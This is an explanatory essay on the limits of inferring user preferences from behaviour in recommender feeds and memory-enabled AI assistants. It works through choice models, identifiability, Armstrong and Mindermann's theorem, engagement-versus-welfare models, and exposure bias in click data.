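# What personalisation cannot learn about users from their behaviour

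## What does a personalisation system observe, and what does it assume?

A personalisation system is any software that adapts what it shows or says to the individual user. A video app puts a different clip at the top for each person who opens it, and an AI assistant can store the fact that a customer is vegetarian and plan dinners accordingly. Recommender feeds, which rank posts, videos or products for each user, are the older and more familiar kind. Conversational assistants with memory became common in 2025 and 2026.

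Personalisation software estimates what a person wants, mostly from records of what they have done. These estimates depend on assumptions about what else the person could have done, how carefully they chose, and whether they still want what they chose last month. The assumptions are often reasonable, and the recommendations are often good. But some facts about users cannot be determined from recorded behaviour, however much of it a company collects.

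*How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy*, from ITIF, a technology think tank that broadly favours personalisation, traces a shift from "the user tells the system" to "the system learns the user". In the 1990s users customised services themselves. My Yahoo, launched in 1996, let people choose the news feeds, weather and sports scores on their homepage. As catalogues grew, configuring everything by hand became impractical, and in 1998 Amazon began recommending products based on purchase and browsing histories. The technique, collaborative filtering, offers a person what people with similar histories went on to choose. By 2016 Netflix was reporting that recommendations drove more than 80% of viewing, so most of what the company could learn about its viewers came from choices among titles its own software had recommended.

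### Behavioural signals

A behavioural signal is anything a user does that the system records and learns from. People send some signals on purpose, such as a rating, a purchase or a follow. Others are by-products of using the app, such as how long a post stays on screen or whether a viewer watches to the end. TikTok (2023) lists likes, comments and follows among its inputs, along with the interests a new user picks and whatever the user marks as uninteresting.

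The social network X has published the code for its feed. According to the trade news site PPC Land, the ranking model uses a user's past engagement (how much a person uses or interacts with a service, as measured by behavioural signals) to estimate the probability of fifteen responses to a candidate post. Eleven are ordinary signs of interest: favourite, reply, repost, quote, click, profile click, video view, photo expansion, share, dwell time and following the author. The other four are complaints: "not interested", mute, block and report.

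All fifteen are responses to a post that the feed shows the user, so none of them can show that the user would have loved a post they never saw. An option's exposure is whether the system showed it to the user at all.

Large platforms typically combine predictions like these into a single score. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used ...*, a paper on redesigning online feeds, describe it as a weighted sum of predicted engagement, survey-based measures of quality and the output of classifiers that enforce platform policy. They judge behaviour to be the dominant input. A practical reason for this is that users' stated preferences are highly informative but sparse, as Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, a survey of personalised AI agents. Developers therefore infer the rest from behaviour.

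### Assistants that remember

Users write to an assistant in sentences, which gives it evidence that a feed mostly lacks. A chat message is still a behavioural signal, since the system records it and learns from it, but it may also contain an explicit preference. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 account of memory in ChatGPT, sorts what the assistant should follow into instructions ("don't bring up Stan again"), personal preferences or constraints ("I'm vegetarian") and implicit preferences. For example, someone who mentions living near San Francisco probably wants local suggestions but hasn't said so, so the assistant has to infer the preference, much as a feed infers a taste from a click.

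Memory quickly became a standard feature. OpenAI began testing it in February 2024, and the early version relied on strong cues, typically an explicit request to remember something. According to the dated updates in OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), ChatGPT could draw on all of a paying user's past conversations from April 2025, and free users got a lighter version in June 2025. OpenAI's June 2026 system reviews past chats in the background and condenses them into a running summary without being asked. It also revises entries as time passes, so by August it records a trip planned for July as one the user took. OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, adds files and connected apps such as Gmail to the possible sources.

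Google took a similar path with Gemini. In August 2025, Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* announced that the assistant would learn preferences from past chats, with the setting on by default. Subscribers got the feature first, and free users outside Europe began to receive it in February 2026 (9to5Google, 2026). In Canada, the setting is on by default for free users too, according to Google's *Use past chats to get more personalized responses*. Woodward's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (2026) described a feature, off by default, that connects Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search to the assistant. Since March 2026, people can also import saved memories from a rival assistant, according to Google's *Release Notes* (2026).

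Anthropic first aimed its memory feature at workplaces. Anthropic's *Bringing memory to Claude* (2025) describes a summary of projects and preferences that users can read and edit. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), memory reached Team customers in September 2025, individual subscribers from October and free users in March 2026. By August 2026 it was on by default for everyone outside the Team and Enterprise plans, although it leaves out topics such as health and beliefs unless the user chooses to include them.

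In 2024, an assistant's memory was mostly a list of notes that the user had asked for. By 2026, assistants were inferring things about users from long chat histories, and from receipts and photographs if users had connected them. Much like feeds, assistants now have a lot of evidence about what someone did and have to infer what it means.

### Revealed, stated and considered preferences

Economists worked on this problem long before computers could personalise anything. The theory of demand explained purchases by the utility that goods gave people, which nobody could measure with any confidence. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed starting from the purchases instead. If a shopper can afford either bundle A or bundle B and takes A, the shopper has revealed a preference for A over B. This leads to a consistency rule called the weak axiom of revealed preference: a shopper who has taken A when B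 was affordable should never take B when A is affordable. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that if a finite set of purchases passes a related test, those purchases are consistent with maximising some utility function.

The definition assumes that the observer knows what else the shopper could have bought. Seeing someone buy an orange reveals very little to a person who can't see the rest of the stall. It also assumes that the shopper's tastes stay the same between purchases, because otherwise a switch from A to B could be either inconsistency or a change of mind.

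A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what a person chose among the available options. A stated preference is one the person reports, in conversation or in a survey. A considered preference is what the person would choose with good information, adequate options and time to reflect. Nobody observes considered preferences directly, because those conditions may never arise.

What a person does, what she says she wants and what she would choose under better conditions can all differ. Suppose a woman watches forty minutes of short clips at midnight. In a survey, she says she would like more documentaries. With a free evening, a clear head and a good list of alternatives, she might have phoned her sister. Lazar and colleagues give a platform-wide example in which many users deplore the heated moral tone of online argument but still engage with posts that provoke outrage. They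 conclude that behaviour is an unreliable proxy for considered preferences, because people underestimate the downsides, lack alternatives or give in to impulse. That seems right, but it doesn't show that what people say is any more reliable. It also doesn't settle which preferences a system ought to satisfy. That depends partly on how preferences relate to welfare, meaning how well a person's life goes for that person, which philosophers dispute.

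### The standard choice model

Samuelson's rule is too strict for real people, who pick differently from the same menu on different days. Later models therefore treat choice as partly random. The most common one, associated with R. Duncan Luce and Daniel McFadden, gives the probability that a person picks option A:

P(A) = exp(b·u(A)) / Σ exp(b·u(x)), with the sum running over every option x in the choice set

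Here u(A) is the utility of A, a number for how much the person wants it. The exponential turns each utility into a positive weight, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to one. The number b measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At b = 0 every option is equally likely, and as b grows the probability of the best option approaches one. The choice set contains the options the person could take and was aware of when choosing.

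A large feed need not use this formula. X's ranking model, for example, predicts clicks and replies without an explicit u. But anyone who treats a predicted click as a sign of what the user wants still assumes, as the formula does, that people tend to choose what they want more, that the options they chose from are known, and that their preferences stay stable long enough to measure.

With only two options, the formula simplifies to

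P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b·(u(A) − u(B))))

Suppose a viewer picks documentaries (A) over comedies (B) 73% of the time. Solving for the exponent gives b·(u(A) − u(B)) = ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. The choices determine only this product, not b or the difference in utility separately. If b is 10 and the difference is 0.1, the viewer chooses carefully but barely minds either way. If b is 0.1 and the difference is 10, the viewer cares a great deal about documentaries but chooses carelessly, perhaps half asleep while the next video starts by itself. The two viewers' records would be statistically indistinguishable, but taking documentaries off the service would hardly bother the first and would be a real loss to the second.

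Analysts usually deal with this by setting b to 1. This convention is harmless for predicting the next choice under the same conditions. But it becomes a substantive assumption when someone treats the resulting utilities as a measure of how much things matter, or compares them between two people.

The choices also don't determine the overall level of utility. Adding the same amount to u(A) and u(B) doesn't change the formula's result, so a viewer who loves both genres looks the same as one who barely tolerates them. But if b stays constant, a system can learn the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities from choices alone. If the same viewer picks comedies over quiz shows 88% of the time, the exponent for that pair is about 2, so the gap between comedies and quiz shows is about twice the gap between documentaries and comedies.

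### What the data cannot settle

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable from a kind of data if enough of that data would determine it. If two different values would fit even an unlimited amount of the data equally well, the quantity is not identifiable, and collecting more data of that kind won't help.

More data would not solve this problem. If the viewer's 73% comes from 100 choices, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 64% to 82%, which puts the product b·(u(A) − u(B)) between about 0.6 and 1.5. With 10,000 choices, the range for the product narrows to between 0.95 and 1.04. But the strength of the preference remains unknown, because any positive difference in utility fits the choices as long as b takes the matching value.

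This problem is not limited to one formula. Around 1960, H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak studied people whose ranking of the options varies at random from one occasion to the next. Choice frequencies determine how often a person holds each ranking when there are three options or fewer, but may not when there are four or more. An observer might learn exactly how often someone prefers tea to coffee and how often they prefer jazz to folk, and still not know how often both are true at once.

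Identifiability always depends on the kind of data, though, and another kind may immediately settle a question that the first never could. Google's own lists of Gemini's known faults include examples. Venkatachary (2026), in *Building Personal Intelligence*, mentions a user who buys the first book of a series, returns it the next day and is then recommended the sequel. If the refund notice is in the same inbox, the system has failed to use the available evidence, and better engineering can fix that. Woodward describes a man with hundreds of photographs of himself at a golf course, who doesn't love golf but goes because he loves his son. Another hundred photographs would fit either explanation, love of golf or love of his son, just as well, but if he said "I don't like golf", that would rule out the wrong one.

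That user knows how he feels about golf and can say so when the suggestion comes up. Three other gaps are harder to notice because they may never prompt anyone to make a correction.

An unexpressed preference is one that has produced no behavioural signal. For example, a man who would love choral singing may never have searched for a choir because he has never come across one. An unsignalled change is a change in preference that the user has neither stated nor yet shown in behaviour. Venkatachary's example is an assistant that suggests an anniversary dinner after a divorce it has no record of. A structural barrier is a lasting condition outside the person's control, such as price, distance, discrimination or poor accessibility, that removes options or makes them harder to choose. A wheelchair user may order takeaway every Friday because every nearby restaurant has steps at the door. If a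 system wrongly includes those restaurants in the choice set, it will attribute the orders to a taste for eating at home.

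## Why can more behavioural data fail to settle what a person wants?

The standard choice formula includes a number b for how reliably a person picks the option they prefer, and analysts nearly always assume b is positive. If b could also be negative, the same choices could reflect opposite preferences. A viewer with b = −1 tends to choose what she likes less, so if she picks documentaries over comedies 73% of the time, she must prefer comedies. An ordinary viewer with b = 1 who prefers documentaries by the same margin would produce the same record.

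Hardly anyone would take the first viewer seriously, even though the viewing data fit her well. The reason to dismiss her is a general belief that people mostly choose what they like. That belief is safe enough for documentaries, but less safe for a man who opens a betting app forty times a day, or for a woman who has spent a month putting off a phone call to a friend she misses. To work out what these people want, an observer also needs to know how their wants lead to actions, and must use the same recorded actions as evidence for both.

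### Every goal fits the same behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a theorem about this problem. It describes a person using three mathematical objects. A reward function R gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person wants to take it. A policy π is how the person would behave in every situation. A planner p is whatever turns R into π, including all the person's reasoning, habits and mistakes, so p(R) = π.

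The theorem assumes that the observer already knows the person's whole policy π, including what they would do in situations that haven't come up yet, so there is nothing left to learn by watching. The observer still has to split π into a planner and a reward function, and the theorem shows that every possible reward function is compatible with π. For any reward function R, we can define a planner p that produces π whatever reward function it receives, so p(R) = π.

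Suppose a woman orders the same curry every Friday. Here are three explanations:

- She wants the curry, and she does what she wants most.
- She wants anything but the curry, and she always does what she wants least.
- She doesn't want anything at all, and ordering curry on Fridays is just what she does.

The second explanation works because two reversals cancel out. If −p is a planner that treats every reward as its opposite, then −p applied to −R gives the same behaviour as p applied to R. Reversing both parts of even a complete and correct account of this woman's goals and biases would give another account that fits her behaviour equally well, in which she wants the opposite of everything she really wants.

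Some gaps in what choices reveal are harmless. For example, choices don't reveal a person's overall level of utility, but that level doesn't affect which option is best. Other gaps can be filled by observing the person's choices in more settings. The gap discussed here remains however many settings the observer sees.

If a company only wants to predict next Friday's order, it doesn't matter which of the three explanations is right, because all of them predict curry. It matters when software acts on the woman's behalf, because the software then needs to know which outcomes are good for her. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the damage as regret, which is how much worse the person does, by her true reward function, than she would have done under the best possible policy. They apply a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. Whatever the software does, there is some reward function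 for which its regret is at least half of the worst regret possible. The woman's behaviour can't rule out that reward function, because it rules out none, and caution doesn't help, because the bound applies to every policy.

In another of the paper's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has both of the remaining tens. That's unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. If she wants to win money, this makes sense because, going by the cards, she will probably win. But it also makes sense if she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win a big hand, and takes his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. Her call therefore doesn't show whether she wants to win or lose. Someone who saw her play a hand when she knew Bob's cards could find out, but only by assuming that she would use that knowledge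 sensibly.

### Why simplicity doesn't pick the right explanation

Scientists often face a similar problem. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, and scientists usually choose a simple one. The obvious reply to the theorem is that observers of human behaviour should do the same, and reject the explanation in which the woman hates curry because it is needlessly complicated.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that this doesn't work. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. The argument has three steps.

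1. Any explanation has to reproduce the person's policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself.
2. The crude explanations add almost nothing to that program. "Do whatever the policy does" is one extra line. So is "want whatever the policy does, and do what you want most", and so is the reversed version. These explanations are therefore about as short as any explanation could be.
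3. A realistic explanation has to add a great deal more, because it has to specify which of the person's choices were mistakes and how bad they were. Experiments on anchoring, for example, found that an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of people's social security numbers, changed how much they would pay for goods. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic account of a shopper has to include the size of this effect for that shopper and each product.

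The first two steps are proofs, given a reasonable programming language. The third is the weakest, a conjecture that Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments. A realistic account of a person would surely be very long, as they say, but human behaviour is also very complicated, and the shortest program that generates it might do so by representing the person's goals and biases. In physics, we could fit every observation with a theory that the universe began as a void and that its only law is a list of everything that happens afterwards. Few physicists take this as a reason to doubt that simplicity helps them find the real laws. If simplicity works in physics despite such theories, it might also rule out the crude explanations of the woman's curry.

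The reversed version of the realistic explanation is harder to rule out. It is only about two minus signs longer than the original, and even that difference depends on the programming language, since a language could just as well have "minimise" as its basic command and build "maximise" out of it. So simplicity provides at most a slight reason to think that the woman wants what she seems to want, and that reason depends on the choice of language rather than on anything about her. Armstrong and Mindermann get much the same result with measures of complexity that count a program's running time as well as its length.

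### What an observer has to add

Observers therefore need assumptions about what people want, or about what counts as acting rationally, that nobody could derive from the behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. One is that b is positive. A much stronger one, from the theory of revealed preference, is that people choose what they want most from what they can afford.

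People constantly make assumptions like these about each other. A friend who watches someone reach for a third biscuit, sigh and put it back has a fairly good idea why. The theorem applies to people as much as to software, so people who agree about what others want must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone.

Two years after the paper's conference publication, Armstrong, one of its two authors, tried to clarify in *Learning human preferences* (2020) what the theorem means in practice. He thinks it is relevant, but not a reason to doubt that anyone can know what people want. In his optimistic scenario, a developer labels a few examples, such as "people are at least weakly rational" or "the anchoring effect is a bias", and an algorithm can then make sense of everything people have written about their desires and mistakes. Without those labels, a psychology paper is only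 more behaviour to explain, because the only certain thing is that a human wrote it.

In the pessimistic scenario, a few labelled examples are not enough to teach an algorithm to separate preferences from biases. Anchoring, for instance, has nearly the same form as a taste. One shopper pays more for chocolate after seeing a large number, and another pays more when hungry. Most people would call the first a bias and the second a preference, but it is hard to write a general rule that sorts such cases correctly. An algorithm might learn the labelled examples and then misclassify everything unlike them.

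For everyday requests, the optimistic scenario looks closer to the truth. Developers train AI assistants on huge amounts of human writing, much of it about wanting things, regretting them and failing to do them. An assistant that knows a user is trying to quit smoking can treat a cigarette purchase as a lapse without formal proof. But the assumption behind that interpretation came from other people's writing and from the developers, and the user's purchases can't confirm it. The assumption is also likely to be least reliable where people disagree. For example, friends of someone who works eighty hours a week may disagree about whether she is ambitious or compulsive, and her calendar can't show which of them is right.

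### Two selves and one session

Many people carry on with something for longer than they would like, though few want the opposite of what they choose. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping the host will move it away. If the bowl had contained salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

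Kleinberg and colleagues' model divides each user of a platform into two selves. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen, and if an item appeals to it, the user moves straight on to the next one. The deliberate self thinks ahead. It decides whether to open the app, but it can close the app only when the impulsive self has lost interest. The researchers take the deliberate self's preferences to be what the user actually wants, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

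The model has four quantities:

- v̄ is the average value of an item to the deliberate self, as long as it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time one item takes.
- q, the "span" of the content, is the probability after each item that the deliberate self still wants more.
- p, the "moreishness" of the content, is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self.

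A session has two phases. In the first, the deliberate self is still interested. This phase lasts for 1/(1−q) items on average, and the user gains v̄ − W from each. In the second, the deliberate self has had enough, but the user continues for as long as the impulsive self stays hooked. This adds p/(1−p) items on average, and each one costs the user W, because she gets nothing from it and loses the time. Adding the phases together gives

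expected session length = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

expected utility = (v̄ − W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

If the expected utility is negative, the deliberate self stays away and the session length is zero.

Suppose that on two video apps, a video that the user still wants to see is worth three times as much as the alternative use of her time, so v̄ = 3 and W = 1. The first app has a span of 0.9 and a moreishness of 0.8. On average, its user wants to watch ten videos and watches four more than she wanted, so her sessions last for fourteen videos and are worth 10 × 2 − 4 × 1 = 16. The second app has a span of 0.8 and a moreishness of 0.9. On average, its user wants to watch five videos and watches nine more. Her sessions also last for fourteen videos, but they are worth only 5 × 2 − 9 × 1 = 1.

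An analyst who sees only session lengths can't tell these apps apart. Swapping p and q doesn't change the probability of a session of any given length, so both apps have the same average and the same share of, say, three-video or forty-video sessions. Recording another ten million sessions wouldn't help, because it would only measure the same distribution more precisely.

In this example, Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform is trying to make its users as happy as possible, and that it goes wrong only because it treats engagement as a measure of happiness.

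### When more engagement makes users worse off

Suppose the second app starts with no moreishness. Its user watches the five videos she wants, and each session is worth 10 units to her. The company then makes its videos steadily more moreish without making them better. Sessions get longer, and each extra video lowers the session's value to her by one unit. At fifteen videos, a session is worth nothing to her, and if the videos become any more moreish, she quits. The company would see engagement rise smoothly and then collapse. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when moreishness is the only thing a platform can change, engagement always peaks at the point where the user gains nothing.

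Moreish content can also be better. Suppose the average value of a video rises from 3 towards 3.8 as moreishness goes from 0 towards 1. At first both selves benefit. When moreishness reaches 0.5, sessions last six videos and are worth 11 instead of 10. After that, the extra value no longer makes up for the lost time. Engagement keeps rising until sessions last about nineteen videos, and by then they are again worth nothing.

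Kleinberg and colleagues compare the content that maximises engagement with the content that maximises utility. If the two differ in both engagement and utility, the engagement-maximising content must be more moreish, or have a longer span and a lower value per item, like a series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. The second case doesn't require any loss of self-control. An assistant that takes six messages to settle what it could have settled in one gets more engagement from a sensible user but wastes her time.

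They also show that maximising engagement gives users nearly as much utility as possible if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. A company that relies on engagement is in effect assuming that its content meets these conditions, which session lengths alone can't confirm.

Other kinds of data can help. The simplest is a survey after each session. On the first of the two apps, a forty-video session usually means that the user was having a good time, and its average value in the model is about 57. On the second, a session of that length usually means that she couldn't stop, and its average value is about −14. So if people's answers track what their deliberate selves think, even a small survey would distinguish the apps. Attendance also helps, because a busier user, whose time is worth 25% more, would still gain from opening the first app but would avoid the second.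 Long sessions combined with few visitors are therefore a warning sign.

Changes to the design can also reveal something about what people want. A prompt to take a break gives the deliberate self a chance to leave, so if many people leave immediately when they see one, they were probably there on impulse. If autoplay increases the viewing of celebrity gossip much more than the viewing of science videos, gossip is probably more moreish. Responses to design changes are also behavioural data, but of a different kind. As Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge, they support such conclusions only if the designer is right about how prompts and autoplay affect people.

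The model is theoretical, so whether engagement and satisfaction diverge on real platforms has to be tested empirically. It's also not obvious that the deliberate self is always right. Someone who plans to spend the evening watching educational lectures but watches football instead may have a better evening as a result.

### Estimating temptation and value separately

One way to deal with a divided user is to measure both sides of her. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give every item two scores for each user. Enrichment, u, is the value that she really gets from it. Temptation, v, is its immediate pull. When she chooses, she picks the option with the highest value of

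λC·u + (1 − λC)·v

and when she rates something afterwards, her rating depends on

λF·u + (1 − λF)·v

The weights λC and λF lie between 0 and 1. The key assumption is that λF is larger than λC, meaning that people care more about enrichment when they rate things than when they choose them. This seems plausible because people tend to rate things after a little thought and often choose on impulse.

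A user's choices and ratings together give two equations for two unknowns, enrichment and temptation. If λC is 0.25, λF is 0.75, and a short clip has a choice score of 8 and a rating score of 4, the only solution is an enrichment of 2 and a temptation of 10. Choices alone could not show this, because an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 8 would also give a choice score of 8.

But the solution depends on the weights. If ratings reflected only enrichment, the same clip would have an enrichment of 4. Anwar and colleagues also try to estimate the weights, but to do so they have to make further assumptions, including that a few hidden features describe each user and each item.

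The assumption that λF is larger than λC serves the same purpose as the assumption that b is positive. Suppose a cynic claims that people's choices show what they value and that their ratings are mostly for show. The cynic can swap the labels "enrichment" and "temptation", adjust the weights to match, and fit all the data equally well. In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin proposed a similar method, comparing what people do with what they approve of to identify which part of their behaviour is bias. He expected it to reduce the number of normative assumptions but not to remove the need for them.

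Knowing what enriches a user isn't enough to make good recommendations, because she also has to choose them. One of the three researchers once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* from Netflix, back when it posted DVDs, and returned it four months later unwatched. He or she finally saw the film on a fifteen-hour flight, when there was little else to do. So Anwar and colleagues also model outside options, meaning whatever the user might do instead of using the platform. Their system recommends the item with the highest expected enrichment:

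P(she picks it) × its enrichment + P(she doesn't) × the average enrichment of her outside options

Suppose a user will either watch a recommended video or gamble online, which has an enrichment of 1. A serious documentary has an enrichment of 10, but there is only a 16% chance that she'll pick it, so recommending it gives an expected enrichment of about 2.4. A cat video has an enrichment of 2 and she is almost certain to pick it, so recommending it gives about 2. An entertaining science programme has an enrichment of 6 and an 84% chance of being picked, so recommending it gives the highest expected enrichment, about 5.2.

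Now suppose her alternative is revising for an exam, which has an enrichment of 9. Revising is less tempting than gambling, but suppose its greater enrichment exactly offsets this, so that it has the same choice score and she is as likely to pick each video as before. The documentary now yields about 9.2, the science programme 6.5 and the cat video 2. The system therefore recommends the documentary, mostly because she will probably ignore it and go back to revising. Ignoring it would look like a failed recommendation in a record of clicks.

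The system needs information from outside the platform to make the calculation. Anwar and colleagues assume that the platform knows when a user has gone elsewhere, that the choice scores of outside options follow a normal distribution, that these scores are unrelated to how enriching the options are, and that short surveys can reveal the average enrichment. The assumption that scores and enrichment are unrelated looks doubtful, since a person's most tempting alternatives may well be among the least enriching.

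In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, this method gave users more enrichment than recommending by clicks, by ratings, by temptation alone or by enrichment alone. It also did better than recommending by clicks or ratings in a test based on MovieLens, a collection of 32 million real film ratings. But MovieLens doesn't record which recommended films people passed over, so the researchers simulated those choices. They also assumed that temptation had no effect on the ratings, and used their own model to simulate people's responses to each system. These tests show that the method works well if the model is roughly right about people, but they provide little evidence that it is.

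### When nobody recorded what matters

So far, the software has had a record of which video the user watched, but not of why. Sometimes the reason depends on something that isn't in the data. Zobel, Vázquez-Abad and Lin (2022), in *When proxy-driven learning is no better than random*, call this representational incompleteness, a gap between the features and measures a system uses and the things people care about.

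In one example, a film service sorts its catalogue into genres such as drama, comedy and thriller. One viewer doesn't care about genre but likes films from Spain, Mexico or Colombia, and the service doesn't record where films come from. The recommender starts with no information about her and shows more of whatever genres she clicks on. In the simulation, she would like half the films in every genre. If she happens to click on three thrillers, the recommender will show her more thrillers, though they are no more likely to suit her than films from other genres. If anything, they are now slightly less likely to, because she has already chosen some of the thrillers she likes. The recommender did no better than one that picked genres at random, and in several versions it did slightly worse.

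In the service's records, this viewer looks the same as one who likes a random half of everything. More clicks would only have added data about genres, and no amount of that can separate the two.

The result depends on two features of the set-up. First, the films she likes are spread evenly across the genres. If they made up half of the dramas but only a tenth of the sports films, genre would help predict her taste, and the recommender could beat chance. Second, the recommender learns from one person at a time. A service that uses collaborative filtering could detect that people who watched one Colombian film often watched others, and recommend those to her without any record of where they were made. Large platforms learn from many users, so such complete failures are probably rare for tastes that many people share.

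In another of their examples, the service wrongly counts every click as a sign of satisfaction. The catalogue has 100 categories, and the service shows a list of twenty items at a time. A viewer likes only one category and doesn't know its name, so she clicks on each item down the list until she finds something she likes. In the simulation where the service listed the categories in a fixed order and hers was near the end, it soon stopped showing her category except in occasional random trials, which became rarer over time. Its estimate of her satisfaction approached the maximum of twenty, while her actual satisfaction fell towards zero. Random lists would have included something she liked one time in five.

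The results were less alarming in a milder version, where the viewer liked four categories to varying degrees and the recommender settled on lists that contained only one of them. That category still satisfied her 88% of the time. Random lists would have satisfied her only about half the time on Zobel and colleagues' own figures, although they suggest that such lists would have served her better. The service's estimate that she liked almost six items per list was still badly wrong.

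Zobel and colleagues also argue that a system can't discover failures like these by itself. That is more convincing for the second example than for the first. Many companies test their recommenders by giving some users a different version and comparing the results. If the film service gave some viewers random lists, it would find that viewers like the one with a taste for Spanish, Mexican and Colombian films clicked just as often on the random lists as on the recommended ones. It would learn that its recommender wasn't helping these viewers, but not what was missing.

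The same test would give the wrong result for the viewer who clicks until she finds something. She makes twenty clicks on each of the lists that never contain what she likes. With random lists in random order, she would sometimes find what she wanted and stop early, averaging about eighteen. The test would therefore favour the worse recommender, and someone would have to ask her, or notice her clicking through everything in order, to find out why.

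Conversation can close some of these gaps, because it doesn't limit people to the categories a developer thought of. A user can ask an assistant for "something Colombian", and the assistant can search for it even if no database has a column for country. But she has to know what she likes. Suppose a woman keeps rewatching a few old films from different countries and genres because they all have the sound of rain on a tin roof, which reminds her of her grandmother's house. A system won't learn this from other people's viewing, and she may not have realised it herself.

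## Which preferences never show up in behaviour?

The woman who loves the sound of rain on a tin roof rewatches her films, so her preference affects what she does, even if nobody can tell why she does it. Other preferences leave no trace in the record. A man who would love choral singing but has never come across a choir can't choose one. A student may know that she would like her whole campus to give up an app for a month, but no app lets her choose that. Other people know what they want but deliberately hide it from companies.

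### The tracks a listener has never heard

Suppose a music service has 1,000 tracks and has played 100 of them to one listener, who liked 60. What share of the catalogue would she like if she heard all of it?

She likes at least those 60 tracks, or 6% of the catalogue. The share she likes is exactly 6% if she would dislike all of the other 900, and 96% (960 out of 1,000) if she would like them all. Without further assumptions, her record is consistent with any share in that range.

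If q is the share of the unplayed tracks that she would like, then

share of the catalogue she would like = 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × q

Her record contains no information about q, so the range is 90 percentage points wide, equal to the share of the catalogue she hasn't heard. Playing her the same 100 tracks for another ten years wouldn't narrow it. If she had rated only 70 of the 100 and liked 60 of those, the range would be wider, from 6% to 99%.

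The service can't safely assume that q is also 60%, because ratings are often "missing not at random", which means that whether a rating is missing depends on what it would have been. Services mostly play tracks they predict a person will enjoy, and people are more likely to rate things they like. Both tendencies make the rated tracks look better than the rest. The assumption would be reasonable if the service had picked the 100 tracks at random, because whether a rating was missing would then have nothing to do with what she thought of the track. Early recommender research commonly made this kind of assumption, according to *PUID* (2026), a paper on hidden biases in recommendation data.

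If the service picks tracks better than chance for this listener, q is probably no higher than 60%, and the range shrinks to between 6% and 60%. But the assumption that a service beats chance failed for Zobel and colleagues' viewer with a taste for Spanish, Mexican and Colombian films.

### Seeing and liking

For someone to click on an item, she has to see it and she has to want it. The click model, a common tool in recommender research, multiplies the two probabilities:

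P(click) = P(exposure) × P(relevance)

Relevance here means that the user would want the item if she saw it. If 6% of listeners click on a track, perhaps 10% of all listeners saw it and 60% would want it, or perhaps 60% saw it and 10% would want it. Xu, Ruan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Learning and Evaluation for Recommender System*, point out that feedback such as clicks and ratings can't determine how likely a user was to have seen an item. A company's internal logs can help because they record what it put on the screen, although not always whether anyone looked. Outside researchers rarely have access to these logs.

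The formula also makes an unstated assumption. Strictly, the second factor should be the probability of relevance among people who saw the item, but the click model uses the probability among everyone. The two are equal only if, among people who look the same in the data, those who saw the item are no keener on it than those who didn't.

A music service might be unable to distinguish between 100 listeners, 20 of whom grew up with folk music. Half of those 20 hear a new folk song, often because a friend sends it, and 90% of those who hear it like it. One in eight of the other 80 hears the song, and only 10% of those who hear it like it. So 20 people hear the song and 10 like it, and the click model implies that half of all such listeners would like it. But if all 100 heard it, only 26 would. To rule out errors like this, the data would have to contain every factor that affects both exposure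 and preference. Xu and colleagues say that this is rarely true, or at least that nobody can check it.

*Unidentified and Confounded?* (2025) examines when clicks can separate the two factors. It analyses a design that is popular in industry, in which one neural network estimates how relevant an item is from its content, and another uses details such as the item's position on the screen to estimate how likely people are to look at it. Suppose song A is always at the top of a list and 30% of users click on it, while song B is always second and 15% click on it. A may be twice as appealing, or the songs may be equally appealing, with half as many people looking at second place. Infinitely many combinations fit the clicks. According to the paper, separating the two factors typically requires the same item to appear in two positions. If B also gets 30% at the top, position accounts for the whole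 difference.

An item can also look unpopular because of what appears beside it, as when a service usually lists a song next to hits. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) describes earlier evidence that choice models reduce this problem, since they treat a click as a choice among the options on the screen. The paper calls a recommender resistant to exposure bias if its eventual rankings don't depend on what it happened to show people. Those rankings may still be wrong because of other biases.

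All these corrections work only for items that have appeared somewhere. A track that a service never plays gets no clicks, however much people would like it.

### Narrowing the range

Recommenders usually estimate whether a listener would like tracks she hasn't heard through collaborative filtering, which uses other people's data. Suppose she has heard 100 of 1,000 tracks and liked 60. If similar listeners liked half of the other 900, the estimate is that she would like 60 + 450 = 510 tracks, or 51%. This assumes that people who agree about the tracks they have all heard also agree about the ones she hasn't. It also treats the other listeners' ratings as representative of their tastes, though they too mostly heard tracks that a recommender had picked for them.

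In *The Deconfounded Recommender*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2018) tried to correct for this. In their example, a film enthusiast mostly watches westerns but has also enjoyed two Korean dramas, although foreign-language films are hard to find where she lives. An ordinary recommender gives the two dramas little weight. Their method uses records of who watched what to estimate how likely each person was to come across each film. This viewer was unlikely to come across Korean dramas and liked both she saw, so the method recommends more of them.

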